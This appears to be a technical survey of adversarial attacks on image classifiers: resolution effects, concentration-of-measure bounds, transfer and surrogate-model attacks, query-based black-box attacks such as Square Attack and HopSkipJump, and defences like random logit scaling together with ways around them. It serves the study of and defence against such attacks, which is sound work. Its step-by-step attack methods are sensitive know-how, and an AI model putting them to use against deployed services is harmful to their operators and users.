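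Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues trained 192 networks, one for each combination of collection, resolution, architecture and defence setting. The four architectures were MobileNet, EfficientNet, ResNet-50 and a classifier built on CLIP, OpenAI's model for matching images with text. The four defence settings were no defence, adversarial training, JPEG compression of the input and denoising of the input. They attacked each image using PGD with a budget so large that the projection had no effect, and stopped when the label changed. For each network, they recorded the mean squared change per input value that was enough to fool it on 90% of images.

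They then compared targeted and untargeted attacks on the most robust network at each resolution. On Food-30, the untargeted figure fell from 0.000315 at 64 pixels to 0.000057 at 400, while the figure for an average target fell from 0.00112 to 0.000149. The gap shrank by almost nine-tenths, but it would also shrink if both figures fell in proportion, so the ratio is more informative. The table gives the square roots of these ratios, which are comparable with the L2 ratios above.

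| Images | Target | 64 | 128 | 256 | 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VegSeed | Average | 1.95 | 1.82 | 1.47 | 1.50 |
| VegSeed | Hardest | 2.50 | 2.12 | 1.72 | 1.77 |
| Food-30 | Average | 1.89 | 1.78 | 1.71 | 1.62 |
| Food-30 | Hardest | 2.34 | 2.24 | 2.04 | 2.10 |
| ResynthDB | Average | 1.86 | 1.51 | 1.59 | 1.97 |
| ResynthDB | Hardest | 2.54 | 1.85 | 1.93 | 2.55 |

Food-30 gives the cleanest comparison because the same network, an adversarially trained ResNet-50, was the most robust at every resolution. There, the ratio for an average target fell steadily as resolution increased. On ResynthDB, it fell and then rose above its starting point. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues attribute this to numerical fluctuations in very small changes. Another possible cause is a change in the most robust network, which was MobileNet or EfficientNet at lower resolutions and a CLIP classifier with JPEG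 compression at 400 pixels.

Targeted attacks clearly need smaller changes per pixel at higher resolution, but the evidence that they stop needing larger changes than untargeted attacks is weaker. The researchers tuned the step size for untargeted attacks but used one fixed step size for targeted attacks, so the ratios of targeted to untargeted change size may be slightly too high. They found no pair of original and target labels for which a targeted attack was practically impossible.

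### Concentration of measure

High-dimensional geometry could explain why the changes get smaller. Suppose every value in an image were an independent random number between 0 and 1. Half of all such images would have an average brightness below 0.5. The average of many random numbers barely varies, so almost every image would be close to the surface that separates the darker half from the brighter half. The typical L2 distance to that surface is about 0.29, whatever the number of pixels, while two images with 150,528 values each can be up to 388 apart.

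This effect is an instance of concentration of measure. In many high-dimensional spaces, any set that fills half the space is close to nearly every point. In a cube with sides of length 1, at least 99.3% of the volume lies within an L2 distance of 1 from any such set.

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, turned this into a limit that applies to every classifier, even a perfect one. Take a label whose region fills less than half the cube. The other labels together fill at least half, so almost every point in the cube is within a short distance of a different label. If the images of that class are spread widely enough, most of them must be among those points. The probability that a random image of the class is already misclassified, or has an adversarial example within L2 distance $\varepsilon$, is at least

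$$1 - U\,\frac{e^{-\pi\varepsilon^2}}{2\pi\varepsilon}$$

This version includes Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues' correction to the exponent. $U$ is the class's highest density anywhere in the cube. It is 1 if the images are spread evenly, like pure static, and larger if they cluster together. The number of pixels $n$ doesn't appear in the formula, so if $U$ stays the same, the same total change is enough at any resolution, and spreading it over more pixels changes each one less.

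Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues extended the argument to targeted attacks. The target's region may fill much less than half the cube, so the attacker has to go further to reach it. If it fills at least a share $V_0$, the extra L2 distance is about

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/V_0)}{\pi}}$$

The extra distance is 0.86 for a label that covers a tenth of the cube and 1.48 for one that covers a thousandth. For a fixed change per pixel, the total L2 change grows with $\sqrt{n}$, so the extra distance becomes negligible in comparison as $n$ increases.

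This theorem requires that $V_0$ not shrink as $n$ grows. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues argue that an accurate classifier must give each label a reasonable share of the cube. But if the real images of a class occupy a tiny part of the cube, a classifier can label them all correctly while giving that label almost no volume.

### Why the bound says nothing about photographs

Real images crowd together because neighbouring pixels usually have similar values. Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, proved that robustness requires such crowding. A classifier can withstand L2 changes of size $\varepsilon$ only if at least one class has nearly all its images in a set whose volume shrinks at least as fast as $e^{-n\varepsilon}$. Crowding alone isn't enough, because two classes could crowd into the same place. If the sets are also far enough apart, a robust classifier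 exists, though the proof doesn't provide a general way to train one.

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues tested for crowding by fitting a box around each class's images, with sides along the directions in which the images vary. They wrote the box's volume as $e^{-\lambda n}$. For VegSeed, the average $\lambda$ was 0.80 at 32 by 32 pixels and 2.91 at 96 by 96.

A box of that volume makes $U$ at least $e^{\lambda n}$, so the bound is useful only if $\pi$ times the mean squared change is larger than $\lambda$. In the experiments, the mean squared change was typically 0.0001 or less, which makes that product about 0.0003 or less. At 96 by 96 pixels, the bound would be useful only if the mean squared change were above about 0.93, which is close to turning a black image white.

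The evidence that $\lambda$ rises is weaker than the evidence that it is large. The collections were too small for the method, so the researchers added flipped, rotated, cropped and compressed copies to get at least 30,000 images per class. That is about ten images per dimension at 32 by 32 pixels but barely more than one at 96 by 96, and a box around so few images can look too thin. But even the lowest $\lambda$ in the study, 0.66, was about 2,000 times too large for the bound to apply. The theorem is correct, but it doesn't explain the attacks on these photographs. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep-learning theory, likewise concludes that concentration of measure probably doesn't explain practical adversarial examples by itself.

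### How much of image space does a label cover?

A chosen label would also be easy to reach if the network assigned that label to inputs almost everywhere. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, a March 2026 study by Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, tests this idea by examining, for each label, the set of all inputs to which a network gives that label with more than 90% confidence.

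To sample this set, the researchers start from an image of random static and follow the gradient that raises the label's probability, clipping pixels to the range from 0 to 1, until the confidence passes 90%. This is a targeted attack with no perturbation budget and no original photograph. They repeat it for up to a million starting images and measure how many directions the results vary in. Their main measure, the participation ratio, uses the variance $\lambda_j$ along each principal direction:

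$$d = \frac{\left(\sum_j \lambda_j\right)^2}{\sum_j \lambda_j^2}$$

If all the variation is in one direction, $d$ is 1. If the variances are 4, 1 and 1, $d$ is 36/18, or 2. If the variances are equal in all directions, $d$ is the full number of dimensions.

The inputs that an undefended CIFAR-10 network confidently assigned to each label had a dimension of about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072. Real photographs of one class had a dimension of about 10 by the same measure, and about 20 by another measure based on the distances between neighbouring samples. For an ImageNet ResNet-50, the confident inputs had a dimension of more than 130,000 out of 150,528, compared with about 20 for photographs. For CLIP, the dimension was similarly high for a string of random letters and for "a photo of a bedroom", and all the sampled images looked like noise.

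"Dimension" here describes how widely the samples spread. Strictly, the set has all 3,072 dimensions wherever an input can change slightly in any direction and stay above 90% confidence. The sampling method also affects the result. Random static varies equally in every direction, so if a small change is enough to reach 90% confidence, the final images will still vary almost equally in every direction. The figure of 3,060 therefore partly reflects how easy static is to attack.

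### What the correlation and the toy model establish

Salvatore and colleagues repeated the measurement on 18 CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench, a public ranking of defended models. Networks with higher robust accuracy had lower dimensions, and random static was further from the inputs they classified confidently. The most robust networks still had a dimension of about 250. For the few labels with the lowest dimensions, some samples from these networks looked like recognisable horses, dogs or deer. The researchers found a similar pattern on ImageNet.

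This is a correlation, because the study did not change a network's dimension while holding everything else fixed. Adversarial training could lower the dimension and improve robustness separately, or the greater distance could itself lower the dimension, since the attack then has to change the static more.

The toy model does establish a causal link, but only for a simple shape. It replaces the confident inputs with a filled ellipsoid of dimension $d$, placed at random in a space of dimension $D$. The expected squared distance from a random point to the ellipsoid is about

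$$\frac{D-d}{6} + \max\left(0,\; \sqrt{\frac{d}{6}} - R\right)^2$$

where $R$ is a kind of average radius. In each direction, a random point and a random centre differ by 1/6 on average when squared. The ellipsoid can close that gap only in directions in which it extends, so each missing dimension adds 1/6. The first term is exact, and the second approximates the ellipsoid by a sphere.

In a simulation with 3,072 dimensions, the squared distance fell from about 500 for low-dimensional ellipsoids to about 50 for full-dimensional ones. This toy model gets the direction of the effect right but not its size. A squared distance of 50 is an L2 distance of about 7, whereas Carlini and Wagner forced a random label on CIFAR-10 with an average change of 0.33. A real network's confident region also need not resemble an ellipsoid.

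### Geometry, data or architecture?

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether high-dimensional geometry, the distribution of real images or the networks themselves are mainly responsible. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, argue that the networks are responsible. Networks usually start training with weights of typical size $1/\sqrt{n}$, which keeps signal strength steady from layer to layer. The linear argument then implies that the best perturbation within an L∞ budget of $\varepsilon$ moves the score by about $\varepsilon\sqrt{n}$. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues proved that this growth holds for almost all common architectures before training. In their experiments, it continued after training but vanished once they penalised large gradients strongly enough.

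The resolution experiment can't distinguish this account from concentration of measure, because both predict the same trend. Shafahi's bound implies that the mean squared change needed falls in proportion to $1/n$ if $U$ stays fixed, and Simon-Gabriel's argument implies the same if training preserves the initial growth. From 64 to 400 pixels, the predicted drop is a factor of 39. The measured factors for the most robust networks were about 15 on VegSeed, 6 on Food-30 and 22 on ResynthDB.

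Shafahi and colleagues found evidence that both the data and the training affect how easily a classifier is fooled. They enlarged MNIST digits by replacing each pixel with a block of identical pixels, and proved that this leaves the best achievable robustness per pixel unchanged. Adversarially trained classifiers needed about twice the L2 change when the width doubled, as the theorem predicts, but classifiers with ordinary training were easier to fool at the larger size, which points to training as a cause. CIFAR-10 classifiers were far easier to fool than classifiers for digits enlarged to almost the same number of input values, even after adversarial training, which suggests that more varied images are harder to defend.

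Another candidate is overlap between the features inside a network, known as superposition. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, controlled this overlap directly in small networks that represented 100 features with 20 hidden units. More overlap generally made these networks easier to attack, and adversarial training reduced the overlap. No method existed for changing superposition in a real network, so in ResNet-18, an ImageNet classifier, they could test only whether adversarial training reduced overlap, using an indirect measure.

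## Can an attack be computed without seeing inside the model?

Almost every attack described so far needs the gradient of the model it targets, which a customer of an online service can't compute. But the customer can compute an attack on a different model and then try the altered image on the service. If it works there too, the attack has transferred.

Szegedy and colleagues tested transfer in 2013 on six small classifiers for MNIST digits. For each one, they computed changes just large enough to reduce its accuracy on the training digits to 0%, then gave the altered digits to the other five. The table shows error rates for four of the classifiers. Two are linear models that differ in how strongly training penalised large weights. The other two are a network with two hidden layers and a classifier built on an autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce its input.

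| Digits altered to fool | Average change per pixel | Error: linear, weak penalty | Error: linear, strong penalty | Error: two-layer network | Error: autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (original digits) | 0 | 6.7% | 21.2% | 0% | 0.6% |
| Linear, weak penalty | 0.062 | 100% | 22.7% | 3.9% | 2.7% |
| Linear, strong penalty | 0.14 | 71.9% | 100% | 47.0% | 34.4% |
| Two-layer network | 0.065 | 38.2% | 23.8% | 100% | 2.7% |
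| Autoencoder | 0.086 | 23.4% | 24.8% | 6.6% | 100% |
| Nothing (random noise) | 0.1 | 5.0% | 18.3% | 0% | 0.8% |

Most of the altered digits caused only slightly more errors in other models than the original digits did. The exceptions were mainly digits altered to fool the linear model with the strong penalty, and the changes to these digits were about twice as large as the changes to the rest.

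In a second experiment, Szegedy and colleagues trained two networks of the same design on separate halves of MNIST. Changes of 0.062, computed for the first network, gave the second an error rate of 5.9% on test digits, compared with 2.1% on unaltered ones. When they enlarged the same changes to 0.1, the error rate rose to 43%, while noise of that size produced only 2.7%. An image that barely fools one model usually won't fool another, so an attacker who relies on transfer should use a change larger than the minimum needed to fool the first model.

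### Attacking several models at once

*Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2016) extended these tests to 100 ImageNet photographs and five networks: three ResNets of different depths, VGG-16 and GoogLeNet. Each network correctly classified between 5% and 39% of the images computed for another.

To do better, they attacked four networks together and kept the fifth as the target. For a chosen label $t$, the attack minimizes

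$$-\log\left(\sum_{k=1}^{4} \alpha_k\, p_k(t \mid x')\right)$$

where $p_k$ is the probability that network $k$ gives the label and the weights $\alpha_k$ add up to one. The untargeted version lowers the average probability of the correct label instead. It left the fifth network with an accuracy between 0% and 6%, depending on which network they had held out.

These perturbations were far from minimal, with a root-mean-square change of about 17 on the scale from 0 to 255. A change of less than 2 was enough to fool a network whose gradients the attacker could use. An L∞ budget of 8/255 would rule them out because it limits the root-mean-square change to 8.

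Forcing an unseen network to give a chosen label was much harder. Images computed to get a chosen label from one network got that label from another at most 4% of the time. Attacking four networks together raised this to between 11% and 46%, with a root-mean-square change of about 30. An untargeted attack transfers if the image leaves the correct label's region in both models, but a targeted attack transfers only if the image also lands in the target label's region in both. Liu and colleagues mapped the labels on a flat slice of the space of possible images, passing through one photograph, and no network used more than 21 of its 1,000 labels there. On another slice, which they chose to pass through a targeted example, the held-out network had a region for the target label, but it was much smaller than in the four networks under attack.

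They also submitted images to Clarifai, a commercial image-labelling service whose model and training data they didn't know. Of the targeted images computed for four networks, 76% received labels unrelated to the true content, but only 18% received labels close to the intended one. For images computed for VGG-16 alone, the figures were 57% and 2%. Clarifai uses its own set of labels, so the researchers judged closeness by eye. Similar attacks now target vision-language models, which take both images and text.

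### Training a surrogate on the target's answers

An attacker who can send inputs doesn't have to hope that an existing model resembles the target. Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, trained a surrogate using only the labels that the target returned. The attacker:

1. collects a small set of suitable images, such as ten examples of each digit;
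2. asks the target to label them;
3. trains the surrogate on the images and labels;
4. makes a new image from each old one by taking a small step along the sign of the surrogate's gradient for the label the target gave;
5. adds the new images to the set and returns to step 2.

Step 4 places new images where the surrogate's output is changing quickly, where another label gives the most information about the target's boundary. When Papernot and colleagues chose images by adding random noise instead, the surrogate failed to learn.

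Each round doubles the set, so 100 starting images become 6,400 after six rounds. The first target was a 95% accurate digit classifier that the company MetaMind had trained automatically on MNIST data the researchers uploaded. A surrogate that started from 100 digits drawn on a laptop trackpad was only 67% accurate, yet FGSM examples computed on it with $\varepsilon = 0.3$ fooled the target 78.7% of the time. Starting from 150 MNIST test digits instead raised the surrogate's accuracy to 81% and the attack's success rate to 84.2%.

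The same method worked on classifiers hosted by Amazon and Google. With 800 queries and a logistic regression surrogate, it fooled Amazon's on 96.2% of digits and Google's on 88.9%. The perturbation limit of 0.3 is large, and all three targets were trained on MNIST data that the researchers supplied. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (2018) points out that the Google service was a tool for training models on customers' own data, unlike Google Cloud Vision, which Google trained on its own large dataset. The results are therefore weak evidence of how many queries it would take to imitate a large commercial model.

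Goodfellow argues that an attacker can improve transfer by querying the target, rather than relying on luck, because the surrogate then approximates the target's boundary more accurately. But the surrogate doesn't have to be accurate overall. On traffic signs, Papernot and colleagues found that examples from a surrogate with 60% accuracy transferred at least about as well as those from surrogates with 71%.

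### Why do two models make the same mistake?

One simple explanation for why the same perturbation can fool different models is that models trained for the same task end up with similar weights. Goodfellow illustrates this with two logistic regressions trained on different parts of MNIST to tell 3s from 7s. Their weights look alike, so the same perturbation works on both.

On ImageNet, Liu and colleagues found that the gradients of their five networks were almost at right angles to each other, which seems to contradict this. But even a small overlap matters in a space with many dimensions. Suppose two models are roughly linear near an image, and let $c$ be the cosine of the angle between their gradients. A step along the first model's gradient then moves the second model's score $c$ times as far as an equally long step along the second model's own gradient. With 150,528 input values, two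 random directions typically have a cosine of about 1/388, or 0.0026. A cosine of 0.05 would look like zero on a chart, yet the first model's gradient would be 19 times as effective as random noise. The attacker would still need a perturbation 20 times the minimum size, which fits the large changes that Liu and colleagues needed.

The networks' boundaries also lined up well in the plotted slices, even where the gradients didn't. In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2017), Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues estimated that adversarial examples fill a connected region with about 25 dimensions. The more dimensions two models' adversarial regions have, the more likely the regions are to intersect.

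Ilyas and colleagues attribute the overlap that training produces to the predictive but fragile patterns in photographs, which they call non-robust features. Two networks that learn from similar photographs will pick up many of the same patterns, so reversing those patterns fools both.

Their main evidence is a relabelling experiment. They take a photograph of a dog, perturb it slightly until a network calls it a cat, and store it in a new training set with the label "cat". They do this for every photograph and train a new network on this set. Many of the labels look wrong to a person. Yet the new network correctly classifies many unaltered photographs it has never seen, so it must have learned something about real cats from pictures that look like dogs.

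*Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) describes two versions of the experiment. In one, the target label is random, so the visible content of the original photograph gives no clue to the new label. In the other, the target depends on the original class, so every dog might be relabeled as a cat. A network that learned from the visible content would then label real dogs as cats and do badly on ordinary photographs. The network still learned the non-robust features, even though the visible ones indicated the wrong label.

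The most direct objection to the random version is that the perturbation may add faint traces of visible cat features as well as non-robust ones. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, calculated that this leakage could account for at least 23.5 percentage points of the new network's 88% accuracy. That is a substantial share, but it is a lower bound and doesn't show that leakage explains the rest. Leakage also poorly explains the other version, where faint traces of a cat would have to outweigh a clearly visible dog.

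Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, questions what the accuracy proves. Wallace trained a network on unaltered images that were all mislabelled, and it still classified ordinary test images correctly at a useful rate. A model's mistakes evidently carry information about the right answers, so a network can learn from wrong labels even without perturbations.

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, accepts that some adversarial examples exploit real patterns in the data, but constructs others that depend on flaws in a single classifier. Ilyas and colleagues' account allows for both kinds. The distinction helps to explain why transfer is so uneven, because an example that exploits a pattern in the data is much more likely to fool another model. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018) reports that between a few percent and almost 100%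 of examples transfer, depending on the models and the data.

### Which improvements hold under equal conditions?

Researchers have published more than a hundred methods for making attacks transfer better, often without comparing them fairly. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, reran many of them on the same 1,000 images with an L∞ budget of 16/255. In most tests, they computed the attack on ResNet-50 and tried it on 12 other targets, five of which had defences. The published averages include ResNet-50 itself, so the last column below excludes that model.

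| Attack | Main idea | Success on ResNet-50 | Average success on the other 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | One step | 49.2% | 28.7% |
| Basic iterative method | Ten small steps | 99.6% | 21.7% |
| MI-FGSM | Adds momentum | 99.9% | 33.1% |
| VMI-FGSM | Also uses gradients at nearby points | 99.6% | 48.8% |
| AdaMSI-FGM | Adapts momentum and step size | 100% | 34.9% |
| MEF | Looks for regions where the loss stays high all around | 99.3% | 75.7% |
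| OPS | Applies many random changes to the image and the surrogate | 99.8% | 90.4% |

The basic iterative method almost always fools ResNet-50, but its attacks transfer to other models less well than single-step attacks because they exploit details of ResNet-50 that other models don't share. Adding momentum improves transfer, and so does using gradients from several nearby points or altered copies of the image. Many later refinements don't improve it further. Of the 21 gradient-based attacks that Wang and colleagues list after VMI-FGSM, ten had a lower average success rate than VMI-FGSM.

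Each of these iterative attacks took ten steps, but some computed many gradients per step, so part of their advantage may come from extra computation. The success rates count every misclassified image, including those that a model would get wrong without an attack. That probably explains why nearly every gradient-based attack in the comparison scored between 40% and 50% on the adversarially trained model.

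Plain averaging over several networks, the method from 2016, is still hard to beat. When Wang and colleagues tested it with four surrogates, it fooled the nine remaining targets 52.2% of the time on average. Only MBA, which samples many variants of a surrogate's weights, was clearly better, at 63.0%. These figures don't support the paper's conclusion that methods with adaptive weights or gradient adjustments outperform plain averaging, since the four methods it cites scored 52.6%, 51.7%, 51.4% and 43.2%.

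Targeted transfer has improved much since 2016. An attack called L2T, which learns how to transform the image at each step, forced the chosen label on 41.5% to 93.6% of images across seven undefended networks. It used only ResNet-50 as a surrogate and made much smaller changes than Liu and colleagues had needed. On the adversarially trained model, its success rate was 0.2%.

### Estimating the gradient from scores

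Some services return a probability for every label. The attacker can then calculate the loss and measure its slope directly, without a surrogate. Brightening pixel $i$ by a small amount $h$ changes the loss by about $h$ times the slope plus a curvature term proportional to $h^2$. Darkening it by $h$ reverses the sign of the first term but not of the second, so subtracting one result from the other cancels the curvature:

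$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial x_i} \approx \frac{J(x + h e_i) - J(x - h e_i)}{2h}$$

Here $e_i$ is an image with 1 at pixel $i$ and 0 everywhere else. In the four-pixel toy photograph, the loss is 0.4193 when the first pixel is 0.49 and 0.3962 when it is 0.51. The change in loss divided by 0.02 is −1.16, which matches the first entry of the gradient from backpropagation.

This takes two queries per input value. For a photograph with 150,528 values, one gradient takes 301,056 queries, and 20 steps of PGD would take about six million. Measuring in only one direction from the original image halves the number of queries but is less accurate.

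A cheaper method changes all the pixels at once in a random direction $u$, whose entries are independent with mean 0 and variance 1. Dashtbani, Dousti Gandomani and Sadeghzadeh (2026), in *Random Logit Scaling*, give the estimate as

$$\hat{g} = \frac{J(x+\mu u) - J(x)}{\mu}\,u$$

where $\mu$ is a small step size. The fraction is approximately the slope along $u$, or $g \cdot u$, where $g$ is the true gradient. The $i$-th entry of the estimate is therefore

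$$\sum_j g_j\, u_j\, u_i$$

When $j$ and $i$ differ, $u_j u_i$ averages zero. The only remaining term is $g_i u_i^2$, which averages $g_i$, so the estimate is right on average, although any single estimate is mostly noise.

The attacker doesn't need to remove much of that noise. An attack that has tried $m$ random directions can only combine those directions, and Fawzi and colleagues found that such an attack needs a perturbation about $\sqrt{d/m}$ times the minimum length, where $d$ is the number of input values. NES, an attack of this kind, needed 1,406 queries on average in Dashtbani and colleagues' tests on an ImageNet ResNet-50. By that rough calculation, its perturbations would be about ten times the minimum length, which can still be within the perturbation budget.

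Other attacks use fewer queries. Bandit assumes that the gradient changes little from one step to the next and is similar at neighbouring pixels. SignHunter estimates only the sign of each gradient entry, which is all that an L∞ attack uses.

### Searching without a gradient

Square Attack, which is also part of AutoAttack, uses random search instead of estimating a gradient. It makes a random change to the image, sends the result to the model and keeps the change if the correct label's lead over the highest-scoring wrong label shrinks.

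This can work quickly on the toy photograph, where panda initially leads gibbon by 1. Suppose the first proposal darkens the first pixel by 0.2. The lead falls to 0.2, so the attacker keeps the change. The second proposal brightens the fourth pixel by 0.2, which raises the lead to 0.6, so the attacker discards it. The third brightens the third pixel by 0.2, and gibbon moves ahead by 0.4. The attack takes three queries after the initial query on the original photograph.

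Changing one pixel at a time would be far too slow on a real photograph, so Square Attack changes square patches. Dashtbani and colleagues set each patch to cover 5% of the pixels at first, which makes it about 50 pixels wide on a 224 by 224 photograph. If neighbouring pixels have similar slopes, a patch can move many of them in the right direction at once, whereas the effects of independent noise mostly cancel out.

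With an L∞ budget of 0.05, Square Attack fooled the undefended ResNet-50 on every image, using an average of 74 queries. Estimating one gradient pixel by pixel on ImageNet would have taken about 4,000 times as many. The attack also succeeded on every image against a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, using an average of 115 queries.

### When the model returns only a label

Scores let an attacker see whether a change helps before the label switches. If the service returns only its top label, almost every small change to the original image produces the same label, so the attacker learns nothing from it.

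Label-only attacks therefore start from an image that the model already gets wrong, however different it looks from the original. They move it towards the original while keeping the label wrong. The Boundary Attack, which Brendel, Rauber and Bethge published in 2018, does this with a random walk. At each step, it proposes a small random move that keeps the image at about the same distance from the original, followed by a small move towards the original. It accepts the proposal if the label is still wrong. Over many steps, the image moves along the decision boundary and gets closer to the original.

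HopSkipJump, published by Chen, Jordan and Wainwright in 2020, replaces the random walk with an estimate of the boundary's direction. It repeats three operations:

1. A binary search along the line between the original and the current image finds a point almost exactly on the boundary. Ten queries narrow the position by a factor of about 1,000.
2. The attack adds many small random nudges $u$ to that point and records $s(u) = 1$ if the label is wrong and $-1$ if it is correct. It averages $s(u)\,u$ to estimate the direction that leads most directly into the wrong label's region.
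3. It takes a step in that direction, which makes room for the next binary search to end closer to the original.

The estimate works because the boundary is nearly flat at a small enough scale, so a nudge produces the wrong label when it points to the far side. If $g$ is the direction at right angles to the boundary, $s(u)$ is the sign of $g \cdot u$. The parts of the nudges that run along the boundary cancel out on average, while the parts along $g$ all count in the same direction. For normally distributed nudges, the average is

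$$\mathbb{E}\left[s(u)\,u\right] = \sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\;\frac{g}{\|g\|}$$

In the toy model, suppose the attacker starts by brightening the third pixel from 0.5 to 1, which makes the model answer "gibbon". The binary search finds the boundary at a change of 0.33. If the attacker's estimate of the direction is perfect, a step of 0.2 into the gibbon region followed by another binary search shortens the perturbation to 0.23. The smallest possible length is 0.18.

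In step 2, estimating the direction from labels takes only about $\pi/2$, or 1.6, times as many queries as estimating it equally well from exact scores, according to a calculation that assumes a flat boundary and a large number of pixels. Most of the extra queries in a label-only attack are needed because it starts far from the original and has to return to the boundary before each estimate. Labels carry no information about direction anywhere else.

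The table compares how many queries the attacks need. Dashtbani and colleagues measured the figures for the named score-based attacks on an undefended ImageNet ResNet-50, with an L∞ limit of 0.05 and at most 10,000 queries per image.

| Attack | What the attacker sees | Queries | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer from four networks (Liu and colleagues) | Nothing | 0 | 94–100%, with larger changes |
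| Surrogate trained on the target's labels (Papernot and colleagues) | Top label | 800–6,400 in total | 79–98% on MNIST, ε = 0.3 |
| Pixel-by-pixel estimate | Scores | 301,056 per gradient | Calculated cost only |
| ZO-signSGD (random directions) | Scores | 1,615 per image | 79.2% |
| NES (random directions) | Scores | 1,406 per image | 99.3% |
| Bandit | Scores | 428 per image | 99.6% |
| SignHunter | Scores | 314 per image | 100% |
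| Square Attack | Scores | 74 per image | 100% |
| Boundary Attack, HopSkipJump | Top label | Thousands per image | Depends on the distance allowed |

The averages for the named score-based attacks count only successful attempts. This makes ZO-signSGD look better than it is, because it failed on a fifth of the images. Unlike the other attacks, a surrogate requires queries only while the attacker is building it, and the attacker can then use it on any number of images.

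### Can a service hide what the attacker needs?

Hiding a model's gradient doesn't stop attacks computed on a surrogate. Papernot and colleagues trained a digit classifier on FGSM examples with $\varepsilon = 0.15$ and attacked it with $\varepsilon = 0.3$. FGSM examples computed from the classifier's own gradient fooled it 10.1% of the time, while those computed on a surrogate fooled it 38.5% of the time. The training had made the gradient less useful to an attacker without removing the inputs that fool the model, a problem known as gradient masking. When they trained with $\varepsilon = 0.3$ instead, the surrogate examples fooled the classifier only 1.3% of the time, so this training did more than hide the gradient, at least against this attack.

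A limit on queries doesn't stop attacks that transfer from existing models, and it would have to be very strict to stop Square Attack. Papernot and colleagues point out that attackers can also spread their queries over several accounts. They also reduced the number of queries used to train a surrogate for Amazon's classifier from 6,400 to 2,000, by labelling only a random sample of the new images in later rounds and alternating the direction of the steps. The attack's success rate fell only from 96.8% to 95.7%.

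Another defence is to return misleading scores. One such defence, AAA, adjusts the scores so that the loss appears to rise and fall in waves, which traps an attacker who always moves toward lower loss. On a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, AAA cut Square Attack's success rate from 100% to 45.8%. Dashtbani and colleagues got around it by reversing the direction of the search after ten failed attempts in a row. This raised the success rate to 81.4%, but the average number of queries increased from 115 to 2,946.

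Their own defence, random logit scaling, multiplies all the logits by a new random number $m$ for every query. The order of the labels stays the same, so accuracy doesn't change, but the probabilities do:

$$\frac{p_i'}{p_j'} = \left(\frac{p_i}{p_j}\right)^m$$

For the toy photograph, the true probability of panda is 66.5%. With $m = 0.5$ the model returns 50.6%, and with $m = 3$ it returns 95.0%. An attacker who compares two replies can't tell whether the image or the multiplier caused the difference.

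With $m$ drawn evenly from 0.5 to 1,000, Square Attack's success on the ImageNet ResNet-50 fell from 100% to 48.5%, and SignHunter's from 100% to 21.4%. When Dashtbani and colleagues doubled the perturbation budget to 0.1, Square Attack's success against the defence rose to 86.9%. The defence also makes the reported confidence little more informative than the label alone for most queries. About 99% of the random multipliers are above 10, and a multiplier of 10 turns a lead of one logit over a single rival into a probability above 99.99%.

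Attackers can try to average out the randomness by sending each image several times. Against ResNet-18, Square Attack succeeded on 36% of CIFAR-10 images without averaging and on 73% when it averaged 100 replies for each candidate image. The tests used slightly different sets of images.

If the service returns the scaled logits, as in Dashtbani and colleagues' threat model, the attacker can remove the multiplier without averaging. In the toy photograph, panda leads gibbon by $m$ and ostrich by $2m$, so the ratio of the two leads is 0.5 whatever $m$ is. The label switches from panda to gibbon when this ratio reaches zero. The attacker can therefore search for changes that lower the ratio, using one reply to test each change. Probabilities with enough decimal places would allow the same calculation, but rounding could prevent it.

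Random logit scaling never changes the top label, as Dashtbani and colleagues acknowledge, so it does not protect against attacks that use only labels, such as HopSkipJump and Papernot and colleagues' surrogate-model attack.

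## Does one attack keep working on new inputs and in the physical world?

An attacker who sends an altered image file to a classifier needs the perturbation to work only once, but stickers on a road sign have to fool many different cars, from many distances and in changing light, for as long as the sign is in view. An attack's reliability is its success rate over all these inputs, conditions and moments, so one successful photograph is weak evidence of it. Attackers raise the rate by optimising the average result over whatever they can't control.

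### One perturbation for almost every image

In the toy model with four pixels, the hand-made perturbation raises gibbon's logit by 1.6 relative to panda's for any photograph, as long as the pixels stay between 0 and 1. This is because a linear model's response to a perturbation doesn't depend on the image. The model therefore stops classifying a photograph as a panda if panda's logit was ahead of gibbon's by less than 1.6.

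Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, showed that deep networks have a similar weakness. They looked for a single $\delta$ that changes the label of most images $x$, including images that played no part in computing it:

$$\Pr_x\left[f(x+\delta) \ne f(x)\right] \ge r \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\delta\| \le \varepsilon$$

Here $r$ is the fooling rate the attacker wants. The algorithm starts with $\delta = 0$ and a set of sample images, and then:

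1. takes the next image and skips it if adding the current $\delta$ already changes its label;
2. otherwise uses DeepFool to find the smallest extra change that carries the perturbed image across a decision boundary;
3. adds that extra change to $\delta$ and projects the result back to within the budget;
4. measures the fooling rate after going through all the images, and makes another pass if the rate is still below $r$.

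Several passes may be necessary because a change made for one image can undo the effect on an earlier one.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed perturbations from 10,000 ImageNet training images, about ten per label, and tested them on 50,000 other images. They set the perturbation budgets for pixel values from 0 to 255. The L∞ budget of 10 is about 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the L2 budget of 2,000 is about 4% of an average image's L2 norm.

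| Network | Labels changed, L2 budget | Labels changed, L∞ budget |
|---|---|---|
| CaffeNet | 85.6% | 93.3% |
| VGG-F | 87.0% | 93.7% |
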